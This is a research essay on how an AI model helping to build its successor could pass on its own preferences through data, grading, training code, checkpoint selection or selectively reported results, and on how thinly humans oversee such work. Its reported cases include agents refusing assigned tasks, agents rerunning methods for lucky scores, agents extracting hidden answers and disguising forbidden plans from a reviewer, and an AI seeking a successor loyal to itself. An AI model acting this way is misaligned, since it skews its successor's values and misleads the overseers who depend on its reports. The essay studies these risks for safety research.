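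Two errors that Anthropic disclosed show how much the code around the data can matter, whether a person or an agent writes it. In one, according to a report carried by Webull, a bug in the handling of training data caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it was supposed to learn only to flag. Anthropic caught and fixed the problem during training. A dataset of bad behaviour can teach a model to recognise that behaviour, but the same dataset becomes harmful if the code trains the model to imitate it. Someone who reviewed only the examples would miss the bug.

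In the other error, the model's private reasoning leaked into the calculation of rewards during reinforcement learning. Anthropic estimates that this happened in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and aims to bring the rate below 0.1%. A fault in the code changed what the grading process could reward, so an agent with permission to edit that code could in principle open the grading channel without writing a rubric or scoring an answer.

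Anthropic's February report treats code and data as separate risks. One of its eight pathways to catastrophe is a model that plants backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, and another is a model that poisons future models' training data. A backdoor might give a later model unauthorized access to a system. That would help a model with bad goals but wouldn't give it those goals, so only some sabotage through code counts as goal transmission.

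A predecessor usually passes on its preferences less directly through code than through data. If it prefers trains and writes travel advice, it will favour trains in the advice by habit. To pass on that preference through a program that removes duplicates, it has to know, or guess, which examples the program will discard and how that will change the successor. Without that knowledge, its errors are about as likely to favour planes as trains. Accidental transmission should therefore be weaker through code, while deliberate transmission depends heavily on whether the agent can read the data and test the outcome.

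The subliminal learning experiments don't contradict this, although Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher could pass on a trait through computer code. Their students were trained on the text of the code, whereas a company normally only runs its training code. But if a company added its own codebase to the successor's training data, the successor would also learn from the text of its predecessor's code, which could be a lot of text at a company where Claude writes more than 80% of the code.

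### Choosing checkpoints and reporting results

An agent that selects among finished runs is limited by how much those runs differ. To see how strong this limit is, take the earlier control successor, which recommends trains 30% of the time, and suppose that repeated runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The predecessor recommends trains 80% of the time. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the predecessor always chooses the run that likes trains most, the average results are:

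| Runs to choose from | Chosen successor recommends trains | Transmission rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 37.5% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 39.7% | 0.19 |

Even choosing among a thousand runs transmits much less than the sample answers did in the original example, where the rate was 0.5. A company would rarely train a thousand full versions of a large model. It might save many checkpoints from one run, but those would usually differ less from each other than separate runs would.

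Other requirements narrow the choice further. If a researcher insisted on one of the three runs out of ten with the best general test scores, and those scores were unrelated to trains, the transmission rate would fall from 0.09 to about 0.05. Repeated selection could make up for this if each chosen model became the starting point for the next set of runs and the variation did not shrink.

The way the agent chooses between runs also matters. Its liking for trains has no obvious way to affect the choice if it ranks the runs by their scores on a maths test. But if it reads sample conversations and picks the model with the best manner, it is effectively acting as a grader, and it may favour the model that likes trains without intending to.

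An agent can also influence a person's choice through the results it reports. For example, two data recipes might be equally good, but one contains more material about trains, which the agent prefers. Test scores for both recipes vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. If the agent runs the train recipe five times and reports the best score, but runs the other only once, the train recipe will appear to lead by about 0.6 points on average. A researcher who picks the recipe with the higher reported score will then usually pick the one the agent prefers.

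The full record of runs would expose this if somebody read it. As each researcher runs more experiments, missing or repeated ones become easier to overlook. Webull reports that in an incident Anthropic disclosed, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and the people in charge learned of it only from a manual review three days later. An experiment on this channel should keep the complete log of runs alongside the agent's summary, and record which of the two the person saw before choosing.

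## Which decisions do people keep, and how closely do they check the rest?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people still choose the direction of research. According to OpenAI's September account, people choose what to research and which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic says its staff are still better than Claude at picking worthwhile problems, judging whether a result is reliable and recognising when to abandon an approach. These statements describe current practice and strengths, and neither forbids agents to make such decisions.

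For goal transmission, the most important decision is what the successor should value. At Anthropic, people took the lead in writing Claude's constitution, which sets out these values. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, but OpenAI's list of human decisions doesn't cover who writes it.

People who control that document don't control everything the successor learns from. Somebody still has to turn it into examples and rubrics, and Anthropic says that in engineering, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Suppose a researcher asks the railway chatbot for a dataset that teaches honest, helpful travel advice, which is a good goal. The chatbot then chooses the journeys and writes replies that repeatedly bring up trains. A company could truthfully say that people set the direction of this work, even though the chatbot had complete control of the data.

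### Deciding, approving and being able to intervene

"Human oversight" can mean that a person decides something, approves it or could intervene in it. These differ mainly in what happens if the person does nothing. The table shows how each would apply to one training choice, the share of the successor's fine-tuning data that is about travel.

| The person's role | Example | If the person does nothing |
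|---|---|---|
| Deciding | A researcher sets the share at 3%, and the agent builds the dataset to match | The agent has no target to work towards |
| Approving | The agent proposes 9%, and the researcher accepts or rejects it before training | Training doesn't start |
| Being able to intervene | The agent sets the share at 9% and starts training, and the researcher can stop the run | Training continues at 9% |

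Suppose a researcher who looks at the 9% mixture recognises the problem 60% of the time. If training needs the researcher's approval, the mixture gets through 40% of the time. If the researcher can only intervene, and looks at one run in 20, they catch the problem 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.6). The mixture then gets through 97% of the time, even though the researcher is just as good at spotting problems.

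OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a decision, because people chose to stop work that would otherwise have continued. An engineer who reads Claude's patch before merging it is approving the work. OpenAI's safety, security and research teams can intervene when an alarm alerts them to a possible security violation during a run.

Approval can become a formality. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses the principle that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance, but says it is still unclear what counts as meaningful approval. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as they automate that work. A researcher who approves the 9% mixture after reading a one-line summary has given explicit approval,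 but probably couldn't explain why the share of travel examples had tripled.

A person can also make a real decision that has little effect. If an agent offers three mixtures with travel shares of 8%, 9% and 10%, the researcher chooses one, but the agent has already ruled out 3%.

### How often people step in

The most useful figure on steering comes from OpenAI. In the six months before its September post, over half of the successful tasks in its four-to-eight-hour category involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

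The four to eight hours in this figure are OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would need for the tasks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead describes them as the time agents took. An agent might finish a six-hour task in 40 minutes, and a single intervention would then mean that a person stepped in once during those 40 minutes.

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It counted tasks with at least one intervention, so a brief clarification may count as much as a complete change of plan. The figure also implies that a substantial minority of the successful tasks, each of which would take a person half a day or more, involved no intervention.

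People usually step in because an agent is stuck or has misunderstood the task, and an agent can pass on a preference without either happening. A researcher will notice and help if the railway chatbot's dataset-building program crashes, but has no obvious reason to interrupt if the program works and produces too many train itineraries. A high intervention rate therefore shows that people are involved in the work, but not that they are checking the parts through which a predecessor could influence its successor.

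Anthropic staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude in the middle of a task steadily less often over the past year, including on the most complex and open-ended tasks. In May 2026, Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier.

At most 24% of Claude's successful open-ended sessions in May could have involved a correction. Out of 100 sessions, Claude completed 76 without one, so the share would reach 24% only if all of the other 24 succeeded after a correction. By comparison, OpenAI's figure for successes that involved an intervention is over half.

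This doesn't establish that OpenAI's researchers supervise their agents more closely. The two companies sort tasks differently, and each uses its own models to judge the sessions. OpenAI also combined six months of data, while Anthropic's 76% is for the end of a period of rapid improvement. Some interventions may also be new requests rather than corrections.

A falling intervention rate could also have several causes. Agents may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be giving them better instructions at the start. Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, found that the more understanding a worker brings, the more good work the agent can do, so an expert's contribution could come mostly before the agent begins. But the rate would also fall if people stopped looking at what the agents were doing, which would make unnoticed transmission more likely.

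### How much of the work people see

Anthropic has released figures on how much agent activity its monitoring systems pass on to people. In August 2026, with about 30,000 agents running at once, software screened every action before the agent could take it. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

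A separate system examined the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

Business Today also reports that the system flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000. If that rate and the weekly count cover the same work, the agents produced 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, and roughly one in every one to two million reached a person through this process.

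If a careful reading took half an hour, reading 50 transcripts a week would take 25 hours, which is less than one person's full-time job. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 50,000 hours, or the full working week of 1,250 people.

People at Anthropic see more of their agents' work than the 50 cases. The researchers who start the agents also read results, test code and look through datasets, and in most of Anthropic's research a person still closely directs the agent. There is no public data on how much of this checking they do. For goal transmission, it would be more useful to know what share of the datasets, rubrics and patches affecting a successor is read by a person before the company uses them, and how much of each one is read.

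How much a person reads can matter as much as whether anyone reads the data. In the earlier example, the railway chatbot wrote 10,000 fine-tuning examples, of which about 300 concerned travel and 240 recommended trains. A reviewer who read 50 examples at random would, on average, see one or two about travel. If those recommended trains, that would hardly seem suspicious. To see 30 travel examples, the reviewer would have to read about 1,000 examples. About 24 of the 30 would recommend trains, which would make the pattern much easier to spot. In either case, a company's records might show that a person had reviewed the dataset.

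### Can human review keep up?

The work people have to check is growing faster than the time they have to check it. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to review Claude's code instead. It reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code, and each colleague now merges eight times as much, reading it with the same care would take the whole working day.

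A company in this position can slow down, hire more reviewers, read less of each change or, as Anthropic has begun to do, give more of the reviewing to models. Slowing down or hiring would preserve human review. If the company reads less or relies more on models, a person may still approve each change, but that approval could be less informative.

The same pressure affects the decisions that people keep for themselves. With Claude's help, Anthropic's staff now generate far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue. Suppose a research lead used to choose among ten proposals a month and now receives 200. The lead may be unable to read them all properly, and so might ask an agent for the best ten. The lead still chooses the project, but the agent has already rejected 95% of the options. An agent that favoured a certain kind of training data could reject the proposals that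 didn't use it.

People may also have to make decisions about new models more often. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. If people must decide whether to use each new model internally and on which tasks, they now do so every month or two.

It isn't clear how much the shortage of human attention is slowing Anthropic down. Anthropic said in June that code review had become a bottleneck. In November, METR said that human researchers remained in control, but it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in capabilities. Both statements could be true, since review could delay individual projects without stopping overall progress, or Anthropic could have relieved the bottleneck by November. If Anthropic did relieve it, whether it made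 human review more efficient or reduced it would matter a great deal for goal transmission. The public version of METR's assessment doesn't settle this because Anthropic redacted parts of it.

### Choosing the next step in research

People may also hand over more decisions because models get better at making them. The most direct public evidence of this improvement is the comparison described earlier, in which a Claude judge preferred the next step suggested by Anthropic's best model to the researcher's own 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

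Anthropic took the cases from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. The models under test saw only the work done before the researcher's detour.

The two best models were Claude Opus 4.5 and then Claude Mythos Preview, which won about 17 more of the 129 cases. Even if the judge made no mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's win rate is roughly 56% to 72%.

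Anthropic chose the 129 moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the 64% does not mean that Claude generally makes better research decisions than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says that this is not a like-for-like comparison between people and models, and uses the researchers' choices as a fixed standard for comparing models with each other.

The result depends heavily on which moments are selected. Anthropic repeated the comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is also some evidence that the judge didn't simply favour Claude, though it could still have a smaller bias.

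The two results can be combined to estimate how a model would do across a mixture of good and bad human choices. If a fraction q of a researcher's choices have room for improvement, and the rates of 64% and 20% apply to the two kinds of moment, the model's suggestion would be better in

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of cases. If one choice in ten had room for improvement, the model would win about 24% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if more than about 68% of the researcher's choices had room for improvement. This is a rough calculation, because the 20% describes the tested models in general rather than Mythos Preview alone, and real decisions don't divide neatly into two groups.

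A model that loses most of these comparisons could still be useful, because a researcher could ask for its suggestions at every step and adopt only the ones that seem better. This might improve the research, but the researcher would then be approving or rejecting the model's proposals instead of proposing each step. As the suggestions improved, the researcher would have less reason to examine each one closely.

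The test measures whether a step moves an investigation forward, not whether the model's own preferences influenced it. Suppose a training run keeps crashing and the railway chatbot suggests removing a large set of flight itineraries. If the itineraries were causing the crash, the judge would be right to prefer this suggestion to a researcher's fruitless search for a hardware fault, but the successor would still end up with less material about flying.

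### Will people keep the same decisions?

Anthropic acknowledges the objection that choosing research problems may matter more than all the work it has automated, and that current training methods might never give a model this ability. It replies that most progress in AI comes from many small steps rather than rare insights, so automating those steps would speed up research a great deal even if people still chose the direction. It also suggests that models may acquire research taste after failing at it for a time, as they did with explaining jokes.

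That reply is about the speed of progress, not goal transmission. A predecessor doesn't need good research taste to influence its successor, and may need only to write the training examples for a project that a person has chosen. A great deal of transmission could therefore occur even if people kept setting research priorities. A company that let agents choose research topics might see very little of it if people wrote and checked all the training data.

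Anthropic thinks that in the most likely future, AI does much of the development work while people continue to set research directions and judge results. The company also considers it plausible that AI systems will eventually design and refine themselves, with people mostly overseeing and verifying the work.

OpenAI's researchers are already giving agents longer and more high-level tasks, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Kahn says this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that the main challenge is to automate research while keeping people involved in the continued improvement of AI. But the system Kahn describes would take over part of the choice of what to research, which is the first decision OpenAI currently lists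 as belonging to people.

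## What have experiments so far allowed their models to do?

Researchers have given models very different amounts of control over a successor. In some experiments, a model writes number sequences and people do everything else. In others, agents have their own computer, a research budget and most of a week to use them.

Three projects from 2026 come closest to the jobs AI companies delegate. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the Anthropic project from April in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports an August study from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which agents repaired ten faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis,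 Kapoor and colleagues) describes a project in which agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers.

The table compares these projects with subliminal learning and with questions about imaginary successors. "Grading" means whatever scores the successor during training, and "final evaluation" means the test the researchers used to judge the result.

| Experiment | Data | Grading | Code | Launching runs | Choice of goal | Final evaluation |
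|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal learning, as in Zhao and Zhong | Model writes it | None | People | People | People | People's fixed questions |
| Weak-to-strong project, Wen and colleagues | Agents select and relabel examples that people supplied | Agents design the training signal | Agents | Agents | People | Remote program |
| Repair of small models, Chen and colleagues | Agents build it, but may not copy answers from themselves or stronger models | Agents design the training signal | Agents; a model approves it | Agents, about 30 minutes per run | People | Separate automated evaluator |
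| Repair of an early Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues | Agent | Fixed in advance | Training method fixed in advance | Agent tests over 50 solutions | People | Automated audit |
| Open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents, within a budget | People set the question; agents choose hypotheses | The papers' original authors |
| Questions about a successor, *Alignment Pretraining* and Hao and Ho | None | None | None | None | People write the options | Count of the options chosen |

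People chose the overall goal in every experiment, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do in their own research. The experiments differ more from company practice in how much people reviewed the work. Agents in all three projects worked for days, and people rarely checked individual datasets or patches, so the results apply best to work at AL4.

### Training small models towards a fixed score

In the weak-to-strong project, a model had to learn to pick the better of two chatbot replies, but its training labels came from a much smaller and less accurate model. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

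PGR = (score under weak supervision − weak model's score) / (score when trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60% and training on correct answers gave 80%, a PGR of 0.97 would mean a score of 79.4%. The formula is similar to the one for the transmission rate, but the top of the scale is the score from correct answers rather than the predecessor's own behaviour, so a strong model could reach 0.97 whether it had picked up many of Claude's habits or none.

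On this scale, the two researchers scored 0.23 after a week of tuning four published methods, and the nine agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.97 after five more days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents' 800 hours of work cost about $22 an hour.

Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with ready-made code for training and running models. It could form a hypothesis, write the code to test it and start a training run at any time. People set the problem and the rubric, chose the two models and the datasets, and gave each agent a broad research direction. The correct answers stayed outside the sandbox. An agent sent its predictions to a remote program, which returned only a score.

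The agents decided which examples to keep, how much weight to give them and which labels to replace, but the replies came from existing datasets and the original labels came from the weak model. In one of the agents' methods, a program rated how well each weak label fitted the strong model's internal representation of the example, then discarded the lower-scoring half. An agent that wanted to favour trains could have looked for a rule that happened to keep pro-train replies. But because the agent wrote a rule instead of judging examples one by one, a preference for trains that it wasn't deliberately trying to pass on had little opportunity to affect the selection.

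A method that worked on one dataset could do much worse on another. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes Anthropic's figures showing that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on a new mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a new coding dataset. A different method had reached 0.78 on the original task. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own judgements badly, because they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

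That attempt also shows how such a project could affect a released model. People took an idea about handling labels from the small model and applied it to Sonnet 4, but they didn't transfer the small model's parameters or the examples the agents had selected. So even if the small model had picked up a preference from Claude, Sonnet 4 could have inherited it only through the method.

The alignment-repair agents had similar powers but stricter rules. For each of the ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. It then wrote a program that prepared the training data and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model without showing the agents any test examples.

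Before each run, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected it if the training data copied answers from the agent or a stronger model. This blocked the most direct route for goal transmission. Of the 1,601 methods, 74% used text that the small model had written. The agents also tended to follow the literature. In 98% of the methods against sycophancy, for instance, the small model learned from its own non-sycophantic answers, as in an earlier published study. Two agents with different preferences would probably have written much the same program. A transmission rate near zero would therefore be unsurprising here, and would be weak evidence about a company that trains each model on worked solutions written by the previous one.

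The best method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

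That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 scored methods. If random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would score about 5 points above its true level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

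They also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. A company could take this as a reason to let agents choose the approach, which would leave people in control of little besides the benchmarks.

One of the study's safeguards also shows how a trait could pass unnoticed. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its samples were small enough that a drop of about 11 points could get through. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A test of instruction-following could miss a drop of that size, and none of the tests looked for a new preference for trains, so such a preference would almost certainly go unnoticed.

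### Control that agents were not meant to have

The table lists the control researchers intended to give agents, but agents sometimes found ways to get more. In the weak-to-strong project, they worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding dataset, they bypassed the weak model by running the programs they were supposed to judge. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions from different random starts, picked the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts.

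An agent that repeatedly selects models this way can make a small bias grow, as in the earlier example of choosing among runs. Here the agent selected for a benchmark score, which has no obvious connection to trains, but the same access would let it select for anything it could measure.

Chen and colleagues restricted such opportunities and afterwards had a model search every agent's record for cheating. The model confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4% of the methods. In 26 cases an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the count includes only the cheating that the model caught.

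Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, but their agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Experimenters therefore need to check the logs as well as the instructions before describing what a predecessor did.

### A Claude model trains its successor

Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller test that was much more like a company training its next model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and asked it to fix all ten alignment failures at once. The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. To keep the work fast and cheap, they let Sonnet 5 create training data but not propose new training methods.

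In around 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is a realistic job for a predecessor, and its result goes directly into a version of a commercial model. But the higher score doesn't show goal transmission, because Sonnet 5 may have passed on its own good behaviour or may simply have assembled useful examples, as any competent engineer would. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a control successor.

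The audit also covered only a limited set of faults. For example, if Sonnet 5 had a preference for trains and its templates mentioned railways, the new model could have acquired that preference without any effect on its score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

At least one company has already used a similar arrangement. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card (OpenAI's document about a model's abilities and risks) doesn't mention this contribution, so experimenters can't learn from it whether Sol wrote data, graded answers or edited code.

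### Broad access without a successor

The agents in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues had the widest permissions in the table. Each agent had full control of a virtual machine, access to the open web and $3,000 of credit for running Claude Opus 4.8, plus more credit for experiments on rented chips. It could delegate work to other agents and had six days to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers also wrote the research questions, helped set the budgets and graded the results.

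The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computing on real experiments. They failed mainly because they abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then responded to criticism by adding caveats. They also left more than half of their Claude credit unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

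Two projects are too few to establish how good agents are at research, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents some help, allowing them extra time and asking them to make their writing clearer. But the engineering result shows that agents can handle data, code and training runs together for days without a person doing the technical work.

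Even with these permissions, neither project tested transmission, because neither produced a successor. One agent studied how to control the personas of language models and fine-tuned several small models, but only as experimental subjects. The other tried to build a detector for unfamiliar data in tables. Even if Claude's preferences had affected every choice in that second project, it produced no new assistant that could inherit them.

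*PostTrainBench* (2026) has the opposite limitation. Its agents post-train small language models, which could inherit a trait from the agent, but a program scores those models on their answers to benchmark questions. An agent could therefore pass on a trait, such as a strong preference for trains, without affecting the score.

### Asking a model what it would do

It takes less work to describe the permissions in a question, as *Alignment Pretraining* does in its successor question. That question is based on a passage from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an AI system tries to align its successor to itself. Claude Opus 4.5 turned the passage into the choice, described earlier, between an obedient successor and a secretly loyal one.

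The successor question is only one of the study's 4,174 questions. On the 2,671 questions based on articles, an ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, while a model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Neither percentage is the rate for the successor question. Changing the answer to that question alone would move a model's overall rate by less than 0.04 percentage points.

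For each question, the model with the lower rate had also been trained on an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faced a similar situation and behaved well. It might have learned the expected answers without becoming less likely to misbehave in general. But its rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no such documents, so memorising particular situations can't fully explain the drop.

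Choosing an option in a question differs from acting with real permissions. The question supplies a technique for making the successor loyal, while an agent on a real job would have to think of one and get it to work. The agent would also need write access to something that affects the successor, and its change would have to pass review. Suppose a model chooses the disloyal option in 20% of answers and would be willing to act disloyally in the same share of real jobs. If it noticed a suitable opportunity in 10% of those jobs and succeeded half the time, it would deliberately pass on its goals in 1% of all jobs.

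A model's answer can also make it look safer than it is. The railway chatbot might always choose to follow its developers' goals, as sincerely as a model can, yet still fill a travel dataset with trains out of habit.

One advantage of asking models questions is that researchers can separate motives without training several successors for every predecessor, as a test with real training would require. Hao and Ho asked models whether a successor should keep the model's own preferences, and whether training should teach the successor to identify with whatever preferences it had. Models that already identified with their preferences chose to keep those preferences in the successor in 96% of answers, and chose to spread only the way of thinking about identity in 3%. This suggests that, in these answers, they cared more about what the successor would prefer than about how it would describe itself.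 The original models showed the same pattern.

### Which combinations are missing?

Studies that do measure transmission mostly let the predecessor write text and leave everything else to people. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), for example, researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT, removed every name for that identity from its output, and used the output to train Google's Gemma. With enough data, the Gemma model ranked GPT first when asked about its identity. The researchers compared it with Gemma models trained on text from an ordinary Qwen model, because even that text could change Gemma's behaviour.

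*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) is closer to current practice because it uses synthetic data about agents. Both the prompts and the model that generated the data affected the student model's traits. However, the study used ordinary fine-tuning as a substitute for reinforcement learning and does not claim that the effect would persist under actual reinforcement learning.

Zhou and Sehwag (2026), in *RSI Control*, found that when agents trained a small model, planted properties took hold more often if the agent controlled the data than if it only set the reward. One would expect this if a reward can only reinforce what the model already does.

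For a company, the more ordinary situation is an agent that has some trait of its own and a normal job to do. Transmission studies cover this when the job is to write responses to prompts that people have chosen, or to supply token probabilities for distillation. A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that measured such a trait in both a successor and a control successor under any of the following permissions:

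| The predecessor's ordinary job | Nearest experiment | What that experiment lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Build a whole fine-tuning dataset, including its prompts, filters and mixture, for a person to review | Sonnet 5's repair of Opus 4.8, by Chen and colleagues | Human review of the data, a known trait and a control successor |
| Score answers during reinforcement learning, using a rubric that people wrote | Studies of self-preference in graders | A successor trained on the scores |
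| Edit training code while people control and approve the data | Repair of small models, by Chen and colleagues | Data that people control, a known trait and a control successor |
| Launch runs and choose which model to develop further | Weak-to-strong project, by Wen and colleagues | A test of whether the chosen model shares the agent's preferences |

The search was limited and could have missed relevant work, especially anything published outside the usual preprint servers. AI companies may also have run such tests without releasing them.

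It also found no experiment that followed a trait through several generations of models while agents did the research. *SAHOO* (2026) measures how far a model drifts from its original behaviour over repeated cycles of self-improvement, but an improvement prompt drives each cycle, not an agent with permission to change data or code. Drift is a broader measure than transmission. If the railway chatbot's fifth version had lost its preference for trains, the drift could be large even though the preference was not passed on.

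## How should an experiment's permissions be set?

An experimenter can give a predecessor the permissions that agents have at a real AI company, or deliberately give it fewer or more. The case for copying a company's practice rests on three premises:

1. How much of a trait reaches the successor depends on what the predecessor is permitted to do.
2. A result can inform a decision about a company only if the experiment's permissions resemble the company's.
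3. Outsiders can learn enough about a company's practice to copy it.

There is good evidence that permissions affect transmission. The other two premises are only partly true, which is a reason to compare several sets of permissions instead of choosing one.

### Permissions matter, but so do the models and the trait

In Zhou and Sehwag's experiments, planted properties took hold more often when agents controlled the data than when they only set the reward. The invented railway chatbot likewise passed on its preference when it wrote examples but not when it fixed bugs.

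However, wide permissions don't guarantee transmission. *AgentHabit* (2026) measured how different models behave on everyday tasks, then trained Google's Gemma 4 12B to imitate recorded work by Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models. Gemma learned only from responses Opus had written, but the score for how similar their habits were barely changed, from 0.604 to 0.601. The trained Gemma was still far more similar to the original Gemma, at 0.908. A different method, which trained Gemma to favour Opus's work over its own, raised its similarity to Opus only to 0.607.

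The choice of trait can matter just as much. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a version of subliminal learning in which the teacher writes summaries. With the same teacher task, a liking for whales passed to the student at close to 100%, while a liking for giraffes didn't pass at all. An experimenter who tested only the liking for giraffes might have concluded that a model can safely write summaries for its successor.

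To reproduce a company's situation, the experimenter should therefore not only copy its permissions but also choose a predecessor and successor that are related to each other in the same way as the company's models, and test several traits.

### What unrealistic experiments can show

Experiments with unrealistic permissions can also inform a decision, because toy experiments can isolate a mechanism that would be hard to find in a realistic setting. Tang and colleagues, for example, studied what in a teacher's number sequences carries its preference. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 of the teacher's sequences. They then took sequences from a model without the preference and replaced every number with a random draw at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. The resulting sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three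 versions of Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

No company would train a model on such data, but the result suggests that shuffling a dataset wouldn't reliably remove a preference from it, which could be useful to a developer. An experiment that copied a company's whole training process would have changed too many things at once to reveal this.

Toy experiments are a poor guide to the size of an effect, though, because small details can change it a lot. In one test in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a student model was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. The training used Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model it is Qwen. When asked about its favourite animal under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% baseline.

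An upper-bound test, which gives the predecessor every permission, can be useful even when a company's exact permissions are unknown. If the predecessor passes on nothing in this test, it should also pass on nothing with the narrower permissions of a real company. A positive result is less informative. It shows that transmission is possible, but transmission might never happen at a company whose staff choose all the prompts.

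The reassuring inference assumes that adding a permission never reduces transmission. This is usually plausible, since an agent can leave a permission unused, but it can fail. An agent that can choose the training method might have the successor learn from its own answers, and so write less of the data than an agent assigned only to write it. A test that lets the predecessor write all the data but do no grading also doesn't set an upper bound on transmission through grading. In the earlier grading example, the successor liked trains even more than its predecessor did. A good upper-bound test therefore has to make the predecessor use each channel.

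Another objection to copying a company's practice is that it can change quickly. Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's rules for Astra both changed sharply during 2026. By the time researchers have copied a company's practice, run the experiment and written it up, the company may work differently. This is a serious problem for an experiment with only one set of permissions, but less serious if the experiment also tests permissions the company might plausibly grant next.

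### When nothing passes under full permissions

A null result under full permissions may not be reassuring if the predecessor was weaker than the model a company uses internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A weaker model that tries to pass on its goals might not find a way to do so, even with all the access it needs.

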